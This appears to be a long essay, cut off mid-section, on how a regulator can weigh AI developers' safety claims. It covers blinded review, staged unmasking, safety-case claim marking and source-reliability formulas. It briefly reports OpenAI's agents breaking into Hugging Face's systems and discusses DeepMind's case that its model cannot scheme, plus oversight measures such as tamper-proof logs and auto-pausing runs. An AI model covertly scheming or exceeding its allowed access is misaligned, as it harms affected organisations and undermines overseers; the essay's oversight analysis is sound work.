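Scientific journals and conferences ask experts to review papers before accepting them. In single-blind review the reviewers know who wrote the paper, and in double-blind review they don't. Unlike the doctors, reviewers have the whole paper, so they have less need to rely on the author's name.

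In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) randomly split the reviewers of a computer science conference into two groups. Both groups received the same papers with the names removed, but one group could see the authors and their institutions on the review form. Every paper had two reviewers from each group. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a positive review by an estimated 1.63 for papers by famous authors, 1.58 for papers from top universities and 2.10 for papers from top companies. This means that a paper from a top company with a 50% chance of a positive review from someone who couldn't see the names would have a 68% chance from someone who could.

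The names also affected which papers reviewers asked to review. Reviewers at this conference bid for papers on the basis of titles and abstracts, and those who saw the names bid for 22% fewer papers and favoured those from top institutions. Tomkins and colleagues point out that this makes the main result harder to interpret, because the two groups may have ended up with different kinds of reviewer for the same paper. It also means that papers did not get an equal hearing. A regulator whose staff choose their own files could have the same problem, and could avoid it by assigning files at random.

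Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) removed this complication in *Nobel and novice*. Two of them, the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and the early-career researcher Sabiou Inoua, worked at the same institute and had written a finance paper together. The editor of a finance journal sent 3,299 invitations to review it and received 534 reports. For the main comparison, the invitation named no author, and the manuscript named only Smith, only Inoua, or neither. The paper had not appeared online, so reviewers couldn't look up who wrote it.

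| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua (little known) | 101 | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Smith (Nobel laureate) | 102 | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |

The reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave higher marks for the manuscript's organisation and for its figures and tables, so they seem to have read the same pages more generously. It could be reasonable to expect more from a laureate's paper when you can't check all of it, but these reviewers had all of this material in front of them.

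The experiment used one paper and one very famous man, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other cases. Huber and colleagues also found that reviewers who had accepted an invitation naming Inoua were milder. When the analysis included them, hiding his name no longer helped him by a statistically significant amount.

Most earlier experiments had similar results. Tomkins and colleagues describe one in which psychologists took twelve published papers and resubmitted them, under invented names and obscure institutions, to the journals that had printed them. Editors and reviewers recognised three, and the journals rejected eight of the remaining nine, often citing serious flaws in method. But in an experiment with 1,498 economics papers, hiding authors' names made no significant difference for authors at the top or bottom institutions, and those in the middle did better when reviewers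 could see who they were.

### Masking the name

The obvious remedy is to remove the name. In a regulator's office, this could work as follows:

1. A clerk who takes no part in the assessment gives each submission a code and removes names, logos, product names and hidden file information.
2. The office assigns the coded files to assessors by lot.
3. Each assessor scores the file and writes down who she thinks sent it.
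4. The clerk releases the names after the scores are final.

The guesses in the third step show whether the masking worked. Masking often fails in science. Tomkins and colleagues cite research in which software identified who wrote a masked paper 40–50% of the time, and 80% of the time when the author had at least 100 earlier publications. The American Economic Association gave up double-blind review in 2011, partly because it was hard to keep authors anonymous.

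Anonymity is much harder to preserve in frontier AI, because only a few companies build the most capable models. A safety submission has to describe the model, its training and its safeguards in some detail, and an assessor who follows the industry would probably recognise the company within a page or two. If the clerk removed everything that might identify the company, little would be left to assess. The employee's letter has the same problem, since an account of what her team did in March identifies the company and perhaps her.

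Masking also hides facts that the regulator needs. The American Economic Association also dropped it because reviewers could no longer judge authors' conflicts of interest. An assessor who doesn't know whether a report comes from the developer or an outside auditor can't ask what its writer was able to inspect.

Even where masking is possible, it makes less difference than its supporters hoped. In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, Tim Pleskac and three colleagues had reviewers assess 530 conference submissions both with and without authors' names. The two lists of top-rated submissions overlapped by only 40%, partly because reviewers disagreed under either system. "By far the biggest effect we measured was the variability between reviewers", Pleskac told UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025). Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) found that masking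 reduced the advantage of prestige less than one might hope, and that reviewers disagreed more when they couldn't see the names. Reviewers who all defer to a famous name will agree, though, so agreement doesn't show that their judgments are accurate.

Pleskac and colleagues still recommend masking authors' names. Reviewers' ratings were about equally good at predicting whether a submission would eventually appear in a journal, whether or not reviewers saw the names. The names therefore added little useful information to justify the risk of favouritism. This test isn't perfect, because journal editors may later have favoured the same famous authors.

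In *No Peeking* (2024), Ballantyne and Celniker propose hiding information that is irrelevant to a task, meaning that it isn't good evidence for answering the question the task poses. A regulator can therefore split its work into smaller tasks and hide the developer's name in some of them. Suppose people have to read 1,000 replies from the filtered model and decide which ones would help someone make a weapon. They don't need to know whose model it is, and short replies reveal less about the developer than a safety case does. A standards committee can likewise read technical comments on a draft test without names when it can check the reasons itself.

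Masking can also help the contract worker who writes in her second language. A clerk could pass on her report in a standard form, so that the assessor is less likely to discount it out of prejudice about her English, which would be an example of what Fricker calls testimonial injustice. The clerk should keep the original, because a summary may lose her point.

### Writing the criteria first

Readers can also change their standards to suit the source. In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) asked people to choose a police chief from a man and a woman, one streetwise and the other well educated. People tended to decide that the job required whichever quality the man had. The preference for the man disappeared when people had to say which qualities were important before they learned who the candidates were.

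For the filter, the regulator would publish rules before any company applies, stating what a test must include, how to count a partial answer and what score passes. It would then apply those rules to everyone and record a reason for each exception. Ballantyne and Celniker describe a stricter form called the registered report, in which a journal accepts or rejects a study on its question and methods before anyone collects the data. A regulator could do the same by approving the developer's test plan before the developer runs the test, when neither knows whether the filter will pass.

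Fixed criteria can still favour one party even when officials apply them honestly. In 1997 Klimisch, Andreae and Tillmann, of the chemical company BASF, proposed a way to grade toxicology studies, and European chemicals regulators later adopted it. A study's Klimisch score is 1 if it is reliable without restriction, 2 if it is reliable with restrictions, 3 if it is not reliable, and 4 if the report gives too little detail to tell. To get the top score, a study should follow an accepted test guideline, preferably under Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), a set of rules on how a laboratory plans, records and archives its work.

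Regulators had good reason to introduce Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) after American investigators found in the 1970s that a large commercial laboratory, Industrial Bio-Test, had fabricated safety data. Under GLP, an inspector can trace a result back to the original records. But compliance is expensive, and university laboratories seldom pay for it, while companies do because regulators require it. GLP also doesn't establish that a study measured the right thing, so a laboratory can keep excellent records of a test that is too insensitive to detect harm.

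Myers and colleagues (2009) made this complaint about bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. They argued that American and European food regulators had given special prominence to two industry-funded GLP studies and much less weight to many government-funded studies done without GLP. In practice, the criterion sorted the evidence largely by who had paid for it, even though it doesn't mention companies.

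Later grading schemes are more specific. CRED, a scheme for aquatic toxicity studies, has 20 criteria for reliability and a separate list for relevance, so a university study can score well on design without a GLP certificate. For the filter, a reviewer would similarly check whether an outsider could reconstruct the test from its records, rather than whether the company's laboratory holds a particular certificate.

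The dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate shows how two public bodies can disagree when they have different rules about which studies to admit. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard. IARC uses only publicly available evidence. EFSA also considered unpublished studies that manufacturers had submitted to keep glyphosate on the market.

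Both rules are defensible. IARC's rule lets outsiders check everything the agency relied on, but it excludes large animal studies that companies never published. EFSA's rule includes those studies, but the companies had commissioned them, and at the time outsiders couldn't read most of them in full. Either rule could affect the outcome without the body that used it favouring anyone.

EFSA and IARC differed in scope as well as in their rules of admission. EFSA assessed glyphosate itself, while IARC also looked at the weedkillers sold to farmers, which contain other ingredients. The two bodies also interpreted some of the same mouse studies differently. IARC gave weight to tumours becoming more common as the dose rose, while the European assessors relied more on comparing each dosed group with the undosed one.

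Benbrook (2019) tried to measure how much it matters which studies an agency admits by comparing IARC with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had judged glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer. On the narrower question of whether glyphosate damages genes, the EPA relied mostly on unpublished industry studies, 99% of which found no damage. IARC relied mostly on published studies, 70% of which found damage. Benbrook had been an expert witness for people suing the manufacturer, so his count is worth checking, and anyone can check it against the agencies' own tables. The count doesn't show which set of studies was right, because journals may prefer to publish positive findings and companies may prefer to commission tests that find nothing.

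A regulator can check for this problem before it adopts its criteria by applying a draft to several past submissions and listing which evidence the draft would exclude and who produced it. A rule that admits only tests on the complete internal system would exclude nearly everyone except the developer, and a rule that admits only published tests would exclude most of the developer's logs. If the two rules lead to different decisions, the regulator should find out why before relying on either.

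### Releasing the source in stages

Forensic scientists have a method that hides the source only temporarily. It grew out of evidence that examiners see what they expect to see. Itiel Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist, and two colleagues (2006) gave five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints each and told them it came from a notorious case in which the FBI had wrongly declared a match. Each pair was actually one that the same examiner had judged a match about five years earlier. Four of the five now gave a different answer about the same prints, though the sample was very small and the suggestion was strong.

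Dror and colleagues (2015) recommend a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. For fingerprints, it works like this:

1. A case manager, who will not compare the prints, reads the whole file and decides what the examiner needs and in what order.
2. The examiner studies the print from the crime scene alone and records its features and how clear they are.
3. She then receives the suspect's print and compares the two.
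4. She may revise her first record, within limits, but has to document what she changed and why.

The examiner doesn't learn that the suspect has confessed, because a confession isn't evidence about the ridges on a finger. The order of the second and third steps matters because an examiner who sees the suspect's print first may find its features in a blurred mark. Ballantyne and Celniker describe a similar practice in journals, where reviewers assess a study's methods before seeing its results.

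A regulator can adapt this by splitting the assessment into two steps. Before the assessor knows who sent a set of test results, she judges how strongly they support the claim if they are accurate and complete. She might record a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the probability that the filter meets its standard from 50% to 75%. The case manager then tells her that the developer sent the results and chose them from several test runs. She considers how far she can trust the results to be accurate and complete, and lowers the ratio to 1.5, which gives a probability of 60%.

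She might have reached the same final figure if she had known the source from the start. But the file now shows that she halved the ratio because of the developer's interest and its choice of runs. Her manager can check whether she does this to every company that sends only some of its runs or just to the one she dislikes, and the developer can respond by sending the remaining runs.

The procedure fails if the assessor recognises the company during the first stage, although even then she has to judge the figures separately from the company. It also leaves her little to assess when a submission is mostly testimony. If the employee writes only that the filter fails, the assessor can't say much about the letter until she knows what its author was able to see.

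People also tend to stick to their first answer. The assessor who wrote 75% may not lower it enough when she learns where the results came from. To avoid this, the office could have a second official judge the source without seeing the first estimate. This takes more staff, so it is best kept for claims that the decision depends on.

### Language models as readers

An office with thousands of pages to read may use a language model to summarise or score them. Authors' names can also affect the model's output, even though it has no career to protect, because it learned from text that people wrote.

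In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate how much they agreed with 4,800 short texts on social and political topics. When the texts had no named source, the models largely agreed with one another. When the researchers attributed the same texts to a Chinese person, all the models gave lower ratings, including one built by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

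The models do much worse at using a source's reliability. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models in about 670,000 trials. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. They then told it that a named news site had given a figure, which was either correct or wrong by a factor of two or three, and asked again. The 132 news sites differed in popularity and in how reliable independent raters considered them.

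A good reader would move further towards a figure from a reliable site, but the models barely did so. The correlation between a site's reliability and how far the models moved was about 0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with popularity was also tiny, at about 0.07, but twice as large. Newer and larger models were better at telling true figures from false ones, but no better at using the source.

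These models gave every source nearly equal weight on questions where they often didn't know the answer and had few clues besides the source. But the sources were news sites, not developers or auditors, and the newest model tested was GPT-5, from August 2025, so current models may behave differently.

Ashkinaze and colleagues also had the models rate each site's reliability before answering again. The ratings were moderately accurate, correlating at 0.41 with the independent ones, and the models then made somewhat more use of reliability. They still followed their own ratings only partly, rather like the Dutch psychiatrists who distrusted companies in general but believed the abstract anyway. A prompt telling the models to weight old and new evidence by reliability also helped them use the source, but made them abandon correct answers more often.

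Models have one practical advantage for staged reading, because they can score a submission without having seen the name, while an official can't forget it once she has. She can give a model the same submission in two separate sessions, one with the name and one without, and compare the scores. She can also substitute another company's name to see whether the score changes. If the text itself identifies the developer, the model may recognise it as she would. She should also check whether that developer built the model she is using.

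## Separating what can be checked from what must be trusted

An official who scores a submission with and without the developer's name learns how much the name changed her score, but not whether it should have. That depends on how much of the submission she can check for herself.

### How an argument can replace its author

In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and the dangers of AI, imagines a man, Arthur, who hears surprising claims from four people. Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record, each make a claim about rocks without giving reasons. Arthur thinks Barry's claim is 90% probable and Charles's 10%. David and Ernie each make a claim about physics. David explains his reasons in detail, with references, while Ernie's explanation contains several leaps of faith. Arthur thinks David's claim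 is 90% probable and Ernie's 10%.

Arthur then asks each of them for the missing information. Barry and Charles give equally good technical cases, and their references check out. David and Ernie have roughly the same credentials. Yudkowsky thinks David should still be far ahead of Ernie, but Barry should now have at most a slight lead over Charles. A speaker's standing adds very little once a listener has all the reasons, though a listener who knows only the standing still wants to hear them.

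He explains this with a causal chain. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts who meet those arguments come to believe it:

truth → argument → expert belief

The expert's belief is evidence for the claim only because it suggests that good arguments exist. Once Arthur has the arguments, the belief adds nothing:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

The vertical bar means "given". Once you know the argument, learning what the expert believes doesn't change the probability of the claim. Probability theorists say the argument *screens off* the expert's belief.

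Yudkowsky gives the example of a garden sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery for 90% of the time it runs. If you know only that it is night, the chance that the pavement is slippery is 9%. If you know that the sprinkler is running, the chance is 90%, whether or not you also know that it is night.

The same reasoning applies to the filter. Suppose the regulator thinks the filter is equally likely to be good or bad, and that good filters pass its short test 90% of the time and bad ones 30%. The developer runs the test, and an engineer who saw the result reports it correctly 80% of the time, whether it was a pass or a failure. She writes that the filter passed. She would write this 74% of the time if the filter is good and 38% of the time if it is bad, so her letter raises the regulator's estimate that the filter is good from 50% to about 66%. The regulator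 then obtains the test log and sees the pass for itself, which raises the estimate to 75%. Her letter can't raise it further, because once the filter has passed, she is 80% likely to report a pass whether the filter is good or bad. If the log had shown a failure, the estimate would have been 12.5% whatever she wrote.

Yudkowsky's result holds only if Arthur knows enough to follow the technical arguments, which are otherwise "just impressive noises" to him. The references must also be accurate, and the argument must contain everything that persuaded the speaker, including any authorities the speaker listened to.

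### Readers who can't follow the argument

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander described failing the first of these conditions in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019). He was convinced by Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric histories of the ancient world, then by the rebuttals, and then by the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that in a field like ancient history, a false argument would sound as good to him as a true one. His finding an argument convincing then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so he does better to ignore the argument and keep the experts' view.

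A reader who replied to Yudkowsky in 2024 pointed out that audiences tend to think they understand technical arguments when they don't. A single flaw can ruin an argument, just as it can ruin a proof, and a partial check may miss it.

If a regulator's staff follow Alexander's policy of distrusting every argument they can't fully assess and deferring to experts, they will often end up deferring to the developer, who employs most of the people who understand the filter. Alexander himself was glad that some people still take strange arguments seriously, because somebody has to find the ones that are right.

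A regulator can measure how well its staff tell good arguments from bad ones. It could insert errors into half of a set of old safety arguments, give the whole set to its staff, and record which ones they accept. If they accept 80% of the sound arguments and 60% of the flawed ones, their approval has a likelihood ratio of 1.33, so it raises the probability that an argument is sound from 50% to only 57%. A regulator whose staff score this poorly on a subject needs outside help with it, even when the next submission seems clear to them.

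### Reasons that the speaker didn't give

The economist Robin Hanson replied under Yudkowsky's post that the conditions hold only in a few technical areas. He wrote that even when people seem to be giving full technical arguments to a knowledgeable audience, they often present "only a small fraction of what convinced someone". Yudkowsky agreed, but thought that people usually err by giving authority too much credit when they could partly evaluate the argument. Reviewers were kinder to a finance paper when it carried a Nobel laureate's name, even though they had the whole paper to evaluate, which supports his view.

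Hanson's reply still limits the formula because the chain contains two arguments, the full one that persuaded the expert and the part of it she wrote down. If the regulator has only the written part, her belief can still be evidence about the rest.

Suppose the engineer saw two tests, each with the pass rates given above, and would endorse the filter only if it passed both. The regulator has the log of one test, which the filter passed, so its estimate starts at 75%. If the engineer endorses the filter, it must have passed the other test too, and the estimate rises to 90%. If she declines, it must have failed the other test, and the estimate falls to 30%, even though the regulator's log is the same. This assumes that the two test results are independent for a filter of a given quality. The regulator should therefore ask her whether she endorses the filter and whether the submission contains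 everything she relied on. It may also have to look for the missing results itself.

Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can eliminate reliance on authority. A good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and hearing the evidence a less informed speaker considered doesn't tell a listener what that speaker missed. Judging whether one step of an argument follows from another may also take thirty years of experience. Yudkowsky would trust a statement about probability slightly more if it came from E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who wrote a standard work on the subject, than if he made it himself. But the advantage is small, and a good argument can overturn it. Yudkowsky found a minor error in one of Jaynes's books "because algebra trumps authority".

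The concession fits a scholar like Jaynes better than it fits a company, because he would have taken the counterevidence into account before he spoke. The developer also knows more than anyone else about the filter's weaknesses, but it may have known of one and still submitted the claim. Its expertise makes it more likely to have found the problem, but that helps the regulator only if the company would have disclosed it.

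### Trust that remains after checking

Checking a reference usually means reading what somebody else wrote. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that more diligence could not remove this reliance on others. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors. No single author could have done the whole experiment, and some lacked the expertise to judge what others had contributed. If knowing the result required having all the evidence personally, nobody would know it. Hardwig concluded that someone can have good reason to believe a claim without having the evidence for it, provided she has good reason to believe that someone else does. She may even be less rational if she insists on thinking it through for herself.

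A regulator that reruns the filter test also relies on others: the people who wrote the requests, the experts who decided which replies would help to make a weapon, and the makers of software that none of its staff have read. But these people don't sell the filter, and the regulator no longer has to trust the developer on that point.

Hardwig's conclusion leaves open how an outsider can have good reason to believe one expert and not another. Alvin Goldman, also a philosopher, addressed this in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He imagines a novice who faces two experts who disagree, and who can't evaluate the subject herself. She has five kinds of evidence:

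- **The arguments the experts give.** She may not follow them, but she can see whether one expert answers the other's objections. Goldman warns that quick and fluent answers may show only that someone debates well.
- **Agreement from other experts.** Numbers count for little if the others would have agreed whether or not the claim was true, as a guru's disciples would.
- **What other experts think of the two.** This includes degrees and professional accreditation.
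- **Interests and biases.** She may learn that one expert gains from being believed.
- **Track record.** She can see how often each has been right.

Agreement and accreditation are also testimony, so the novice has to judge another set of experts. Goldman finds track records the most promising, since a novice who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still check the sky on the day an astronomer predicted. An evaluator can likewise ask for predictions that can be checked later, such as how many requests the filter will miss in its first month.

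A novice who hears from two experts who disagree is also better off than many regulators. Regulators often receive a developer's submission with nobody arguing against it, so they cannot observe how objections are answered.

### Critics with nothing of their own to show

Critics of a safety case have often never built a filter or written a safety case themselves, and developers may say that this disqualifies them. A similar complaint started an argument on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, where some members objected to people who criticized others' posts but rarely wrote their own.

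Zack Davis defended the critics in *Critic Contributions Are Logically Irrelevant* (2025). He had published a mathematical post that overlooked the fact that some continuous functions grow without limit, and a commenter pointed out the mistake. The comment was valuable because it alerted readers to the error. It would have been just as valuable from someone who had never been to school, a language model, or a program printing random characters that happened to produce the same words. Davis describes this as the text screening off whatever produced it, meaning that once readers have the text, its source doesn't affect its value.

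He added that a comment's author is completely irrelevant to judging it only when readers know for certain what it is worth. When they are unsure, the author's record can reasonably affect their estimate. Nobody would let the random program post comments, because almost everything it printed would be gibberish. Athletes who can't tell good advice from bad are right to prefer a coach who has played. But Davis doubted that writing posts prepares anyone to write comments the way playing prepares someone to coach.

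Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, replied that readers can seldom verify a criticism without much effort. Outside the most technical subjects, he said, a critic is usually asking for a long exchange, and criticism is often easy to produce and hard to evaluate. Readers therefore want some sign that the exchange will be worth their time, such as good work of the critic's own. Another reader asked why they couldn't judge critics by their earlier criticisms, which seems fairer. A third noted that people who can't do the mathematics can accept a correction from a known mathematician at once, but have to work through a stranger's correction or wait for someone else to do so.

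Davis and Habryka disagree less than it appears, because Davis is mainly discussing how good a criticism is, while Habryka is discussing how to decide which ones to read. If an outsider sends the regulator twenty requests that get past the filter, an assistant can try them in a morning, and the sender's history is irrelevant. If the outsider writes that the whole test is unrealistic, checking the claim may take three weeks. The regulator can then use the sender's past criticisms to decide whether to check now or later, but once it has done the work, it shouldn't use them to decide whether the test is realistic.

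### How a safety case is built

Safety cases came to AI from other industries where failures kill people, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thinks that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety is probably infeasible, but that the argument for its safety should at least be clear and checkable. It expects a full case could run to hundreds of pages.

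*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into four components. The objectives state what the developer must achieve for the system to count as safe enough. The arguments explain why the developer has met those objectives, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets out where the case applies. Developers can choose the methods that best suit a particular system, which uses their expertise and keeps the format usable as the technology changes rapidly. This flexibility also lets the developer decide how to argue that the system is safe, so an assessor can't assume that two cases address the same issues.

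The format helps an evaluator because it makes the developer write down steps that it could otherwise leave the reader to assume. But a well-organised case may still contain a great deal of testimony. This is hard to see in the diagrams developers often use to present these arguments, because a box supported by a test log looks much like one supported only by a sentence.

### Marking every claim

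An evaluator can give every claim one of three marks to show how far it has been checked. *Recomputed* means she ran the test or did the calculation herself. *Inspected* means someone outside the developer examined the underlying material and told her what they found. *Asserted* means she has only the developer's word.

OpenAI described an example of inspection from its release of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. The company had trained the model for dangerous tasks to find out how capable a malicious user could make it. Repeating this training would have taken a lot of resources, so outside assessors reviewed OpenAI's methods and results. They could criticise the methods, but an evaluator who relies on their review should remember that they didn't reproduce the results.

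The marking goes as follows:

1. Split the case into statements that can each be true or false separately. "We tested the filter thoroughly and it works" contains at least two.
2. For each statement, write down what material would settle it and who holds that material.
3. Mark what somebody has actually done. A test that the evaluator could run but hasn't run is still asserted.
4. Work up to the conclusion. If it needs all of its premises, it gets the weakest mark among them. If either of two separate arguments would be enough, it gets the mark of the better one.
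5. Take the asserted claims that the conclusion needs and ask whether the developer can supply something that would improve their mark.

In the filter case, a very short safety case might have six claims.

| Claim | What the regulator has | Mark | Whose word it still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter stopped 994 of 1,000 requests in the prescribed test | The filter and the requests, which its staff ran again | Recomputed | Nobody's at the developer |
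| The score wasn't luck | A calculation: a filter that really stops 98.5% would score this well less than 1% of the time | Recomputed | Nobody's |
| The developer didn't train the filter on the test requests | The auditor's report on a search of the training data | Inspected | The auditor's, and the developer's that it handed over all the data |
| Customers will get the same filter that the regulator tested | A sentence in the submission | Asserted | The developer's |
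| The filter will stay on for every customer | A promise in the submission | Asserted | The developer's |
| The developer's staff know of no easy way round the filter | A statement signed by the head of safety | Asserted | The developer's |

The figure of 994 would probably be on the first page, and it requires the least trust. The regulator has confirmed it exactly, but wants to know whether the filter on sale meets the standard. That also depends on the tested filter being the same as the one customers buy, so the conclusion is still only asserted.

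Some of these marks are easy to improve. After the release, a member of staff can open an ordinary customer account and send the same requests through it. The promise to keep the filter on will need repeated checks of this kind. Testing the filter can't show what the developer's staff know, so the claim about their knowledge will depend on trusting people for as long as it stays in the case. The employee's letter matters most for this claim, since she may know of a way round the filter.

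Her letter is marked the same way. If she attaches requests that defeat the filter and the regulator confirms that they do, that part is marked "recomputed". Her statement that managers knew about the requests in March is marked "asserted" until someone finds the messages. The marks don't show how far to believe an asserted claim, and an evaluator who treated all such claims as worthless would discard much of the available evidence.

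### The marks on a published case

Google DeepMind has published a safety case that outsiders have examined in roughly this way. The company argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. It reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances, to do such harm. DeepMind's tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them.

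Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months on the review described in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, with six people each working roughly a day a week. They had little contact with DeepMind. They praised the safety case for being unusually explicit and commended DeepMind for publishing the code of its tests. Anyone with access to the right version of the model could use that code to rerun the tests instead of trusting the reported results.

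The premises about what a model would need to cause severe harm had weaker support than DeepMind's labels suggested. One premise was that humans under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind labelled its evidence for this "threat modelling and examples", but Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph, with no formal threat modelling or worked examples. Another premise was that severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness. DeepMind labelled the evidence for it "expert consensus" and cited two sources. The reviewers read both and thought they supported at most a weaker claim, that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

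Barrett and colleagues could challenge the premise about humans without access to the company, because it is a statement about the world. They pointed to two incidents that involved no stealth. The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, and a 2012 error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million after 45 minutes of mistaken orders.

DeepMind could fairly answer that the Knight Capital and CrowdStrike incidents were both accidents, while its premise concerned people who mean to do harm. The Knight Capital loss also falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike case is stronger, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone, and it shows that one change through a trusted channel can do enormous damage under ordinary controls. It doesn't settle whether a hostile insider could do the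 same without unusual stealth, so the top claim still depends on a premise that has been asserted but not shown.

The reviewers couldn't say what evidence would settle other claims. DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm, so the reviewers used their own threshold. It also hadn't said whether "the model" included tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. An evaluator should send statements like these back for rewriting before she marks them.

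### What OpenAI's proposal would make checkable

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Two months later, OpenAI proposed guidelines for safety cases covering reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards good results. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any such training run on a frontier model continues. The company describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

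In *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. The managers in charge of the training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. This gives people inside OpenAI good reasons to read the case carefully. But a regulator would still have only the developer's word for a claim, even if all of these managers had examined it.

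Other parts of the proposal would give outsiders something to examine. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes records of the agents' actions, kept in storage that nobody can overwrite. An inspector who reads them later knows that nobody has edited them, but she still has to ask whether any were left out. OpenAI also wants a run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time. A regulator with permission could test that claim in an afternoon by raising a false alert and watching whether the run stops.

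The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express notes, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company, so a regulator couldn't rely on such a safety case for a filter that operates after release. By November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that models had to pass a safety review before each new stage, including release. The possible reviewers and overseers it named, a safety advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board, both belong to OpenAI.

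That month it also signed agreements with four outside assessors. Depending on the task, they may get access to saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and to the staff who did the work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Claims they confirm from the material can count as inspected, but what the staff tell them needs more care. Under terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research, one of the four, can publish information from those conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. A finding that rests on OpenAI's attestation still counts as asserted, even in Apollo's report, so the regulator should ask Apollo which findings it established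 for itself.

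## Deciding how much an unverified statement counts

After marking a claim as asserted, meaning that it depends on somebody's word, a regulator still has to decide how far to believe it. For every source, the regulator can ask how likely the source is to be reporting the truth and what the source would say if it weren't.

### A formula for a source's word

Hahn and colleagues use a simple model of a source that goes back to the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. With probability r, the source's report tracks the truth, so the source says "safe" when the filter meets its standard and "unsafe" when it doesn't. Otherwise, the report has no connection with the filter, and the source says "safe" with probability a.

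The number r is the source's reliability, and a describes how far it leans towards "safe" when it isn't being reliable. A source with no stake in the answer might have an a of 0.5, meaning it leans neither way. A developer that wants to sell its model will lean heavily towards "safe", so its a might be 0.95.

A source can call a good filter safe in two ways. Either it is tracking the truth, which has probability r, or it isn't and says "safe" anyway, which has probability (1 − r)a. It can call a bad filter safe only in the second way. Dividing one probability by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

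ratio for "safe" = [r + (1 − r)a] / [(1 − r)a]

When the source says "unsafe", the same reasoning gives a ratio against the claim, with 1 − a in place of a:

ratio for "unsafe" = [r + (1 − r)(1 − a)] / [(1 − r)(1 − a)]

Haenni and Hartmann (2005), in *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources*, give an equivalent formula for any number of reports.

The example claim starts at a probability of 50%. A disinterested source with an r of 0.7 calls 85% of good filters safe and 15% of bad ones, a ratio of 5.7. The ratio for "unsafe" is also 5.7, so either report shifts the regulator's probability by the same amount. The developer has the same r, but because its a is 0.95, its two possible reports carry very different weight.

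| Source | r | a | Probability after "safe" | Probability after "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested source | 0.7 | 0.5 | 85% | 15% |
| Interested developer | 0.7 | 0.95 | 78% | 2% |
| Interested developer with poor reliability | 0.2 | 0.95 | 56% | 14% |
| Employee with a grievance | 0.7 | 0.1 | 96% | 22% |

The developer's "safe" has a ratio of 3.5, which is lower than the disinterested source's but still useful, while its "unsafe" has a ratio of about 48. The reverse is true of the employee, who has a grievance and is likely to complain, so she is most convincing when she defends the company.

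These values of r and a are invented, but a regulator can estimate the real ones if it later finds out which filters were good. Suppose a developer called 49 of 50 good filters safe, and 14 of 50 bad ones. Then r is the difference between the two rates, 98% and 28%, or 0.70. Dividing 28% by 1 − r gives an a of about 0.93. Few regulators will have a hundred past cases from one company, and with ten the estimate would be very rough.

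Several things could affect r, including what the source was able to inspect, how competent it is and how much it would lose if someone caught it lying. The value of r can also differ between two sentences in the same letter. The employee may be very reliable about which tests her own team ran and much less so about why her managers ignored them.

### Why a better test may not help

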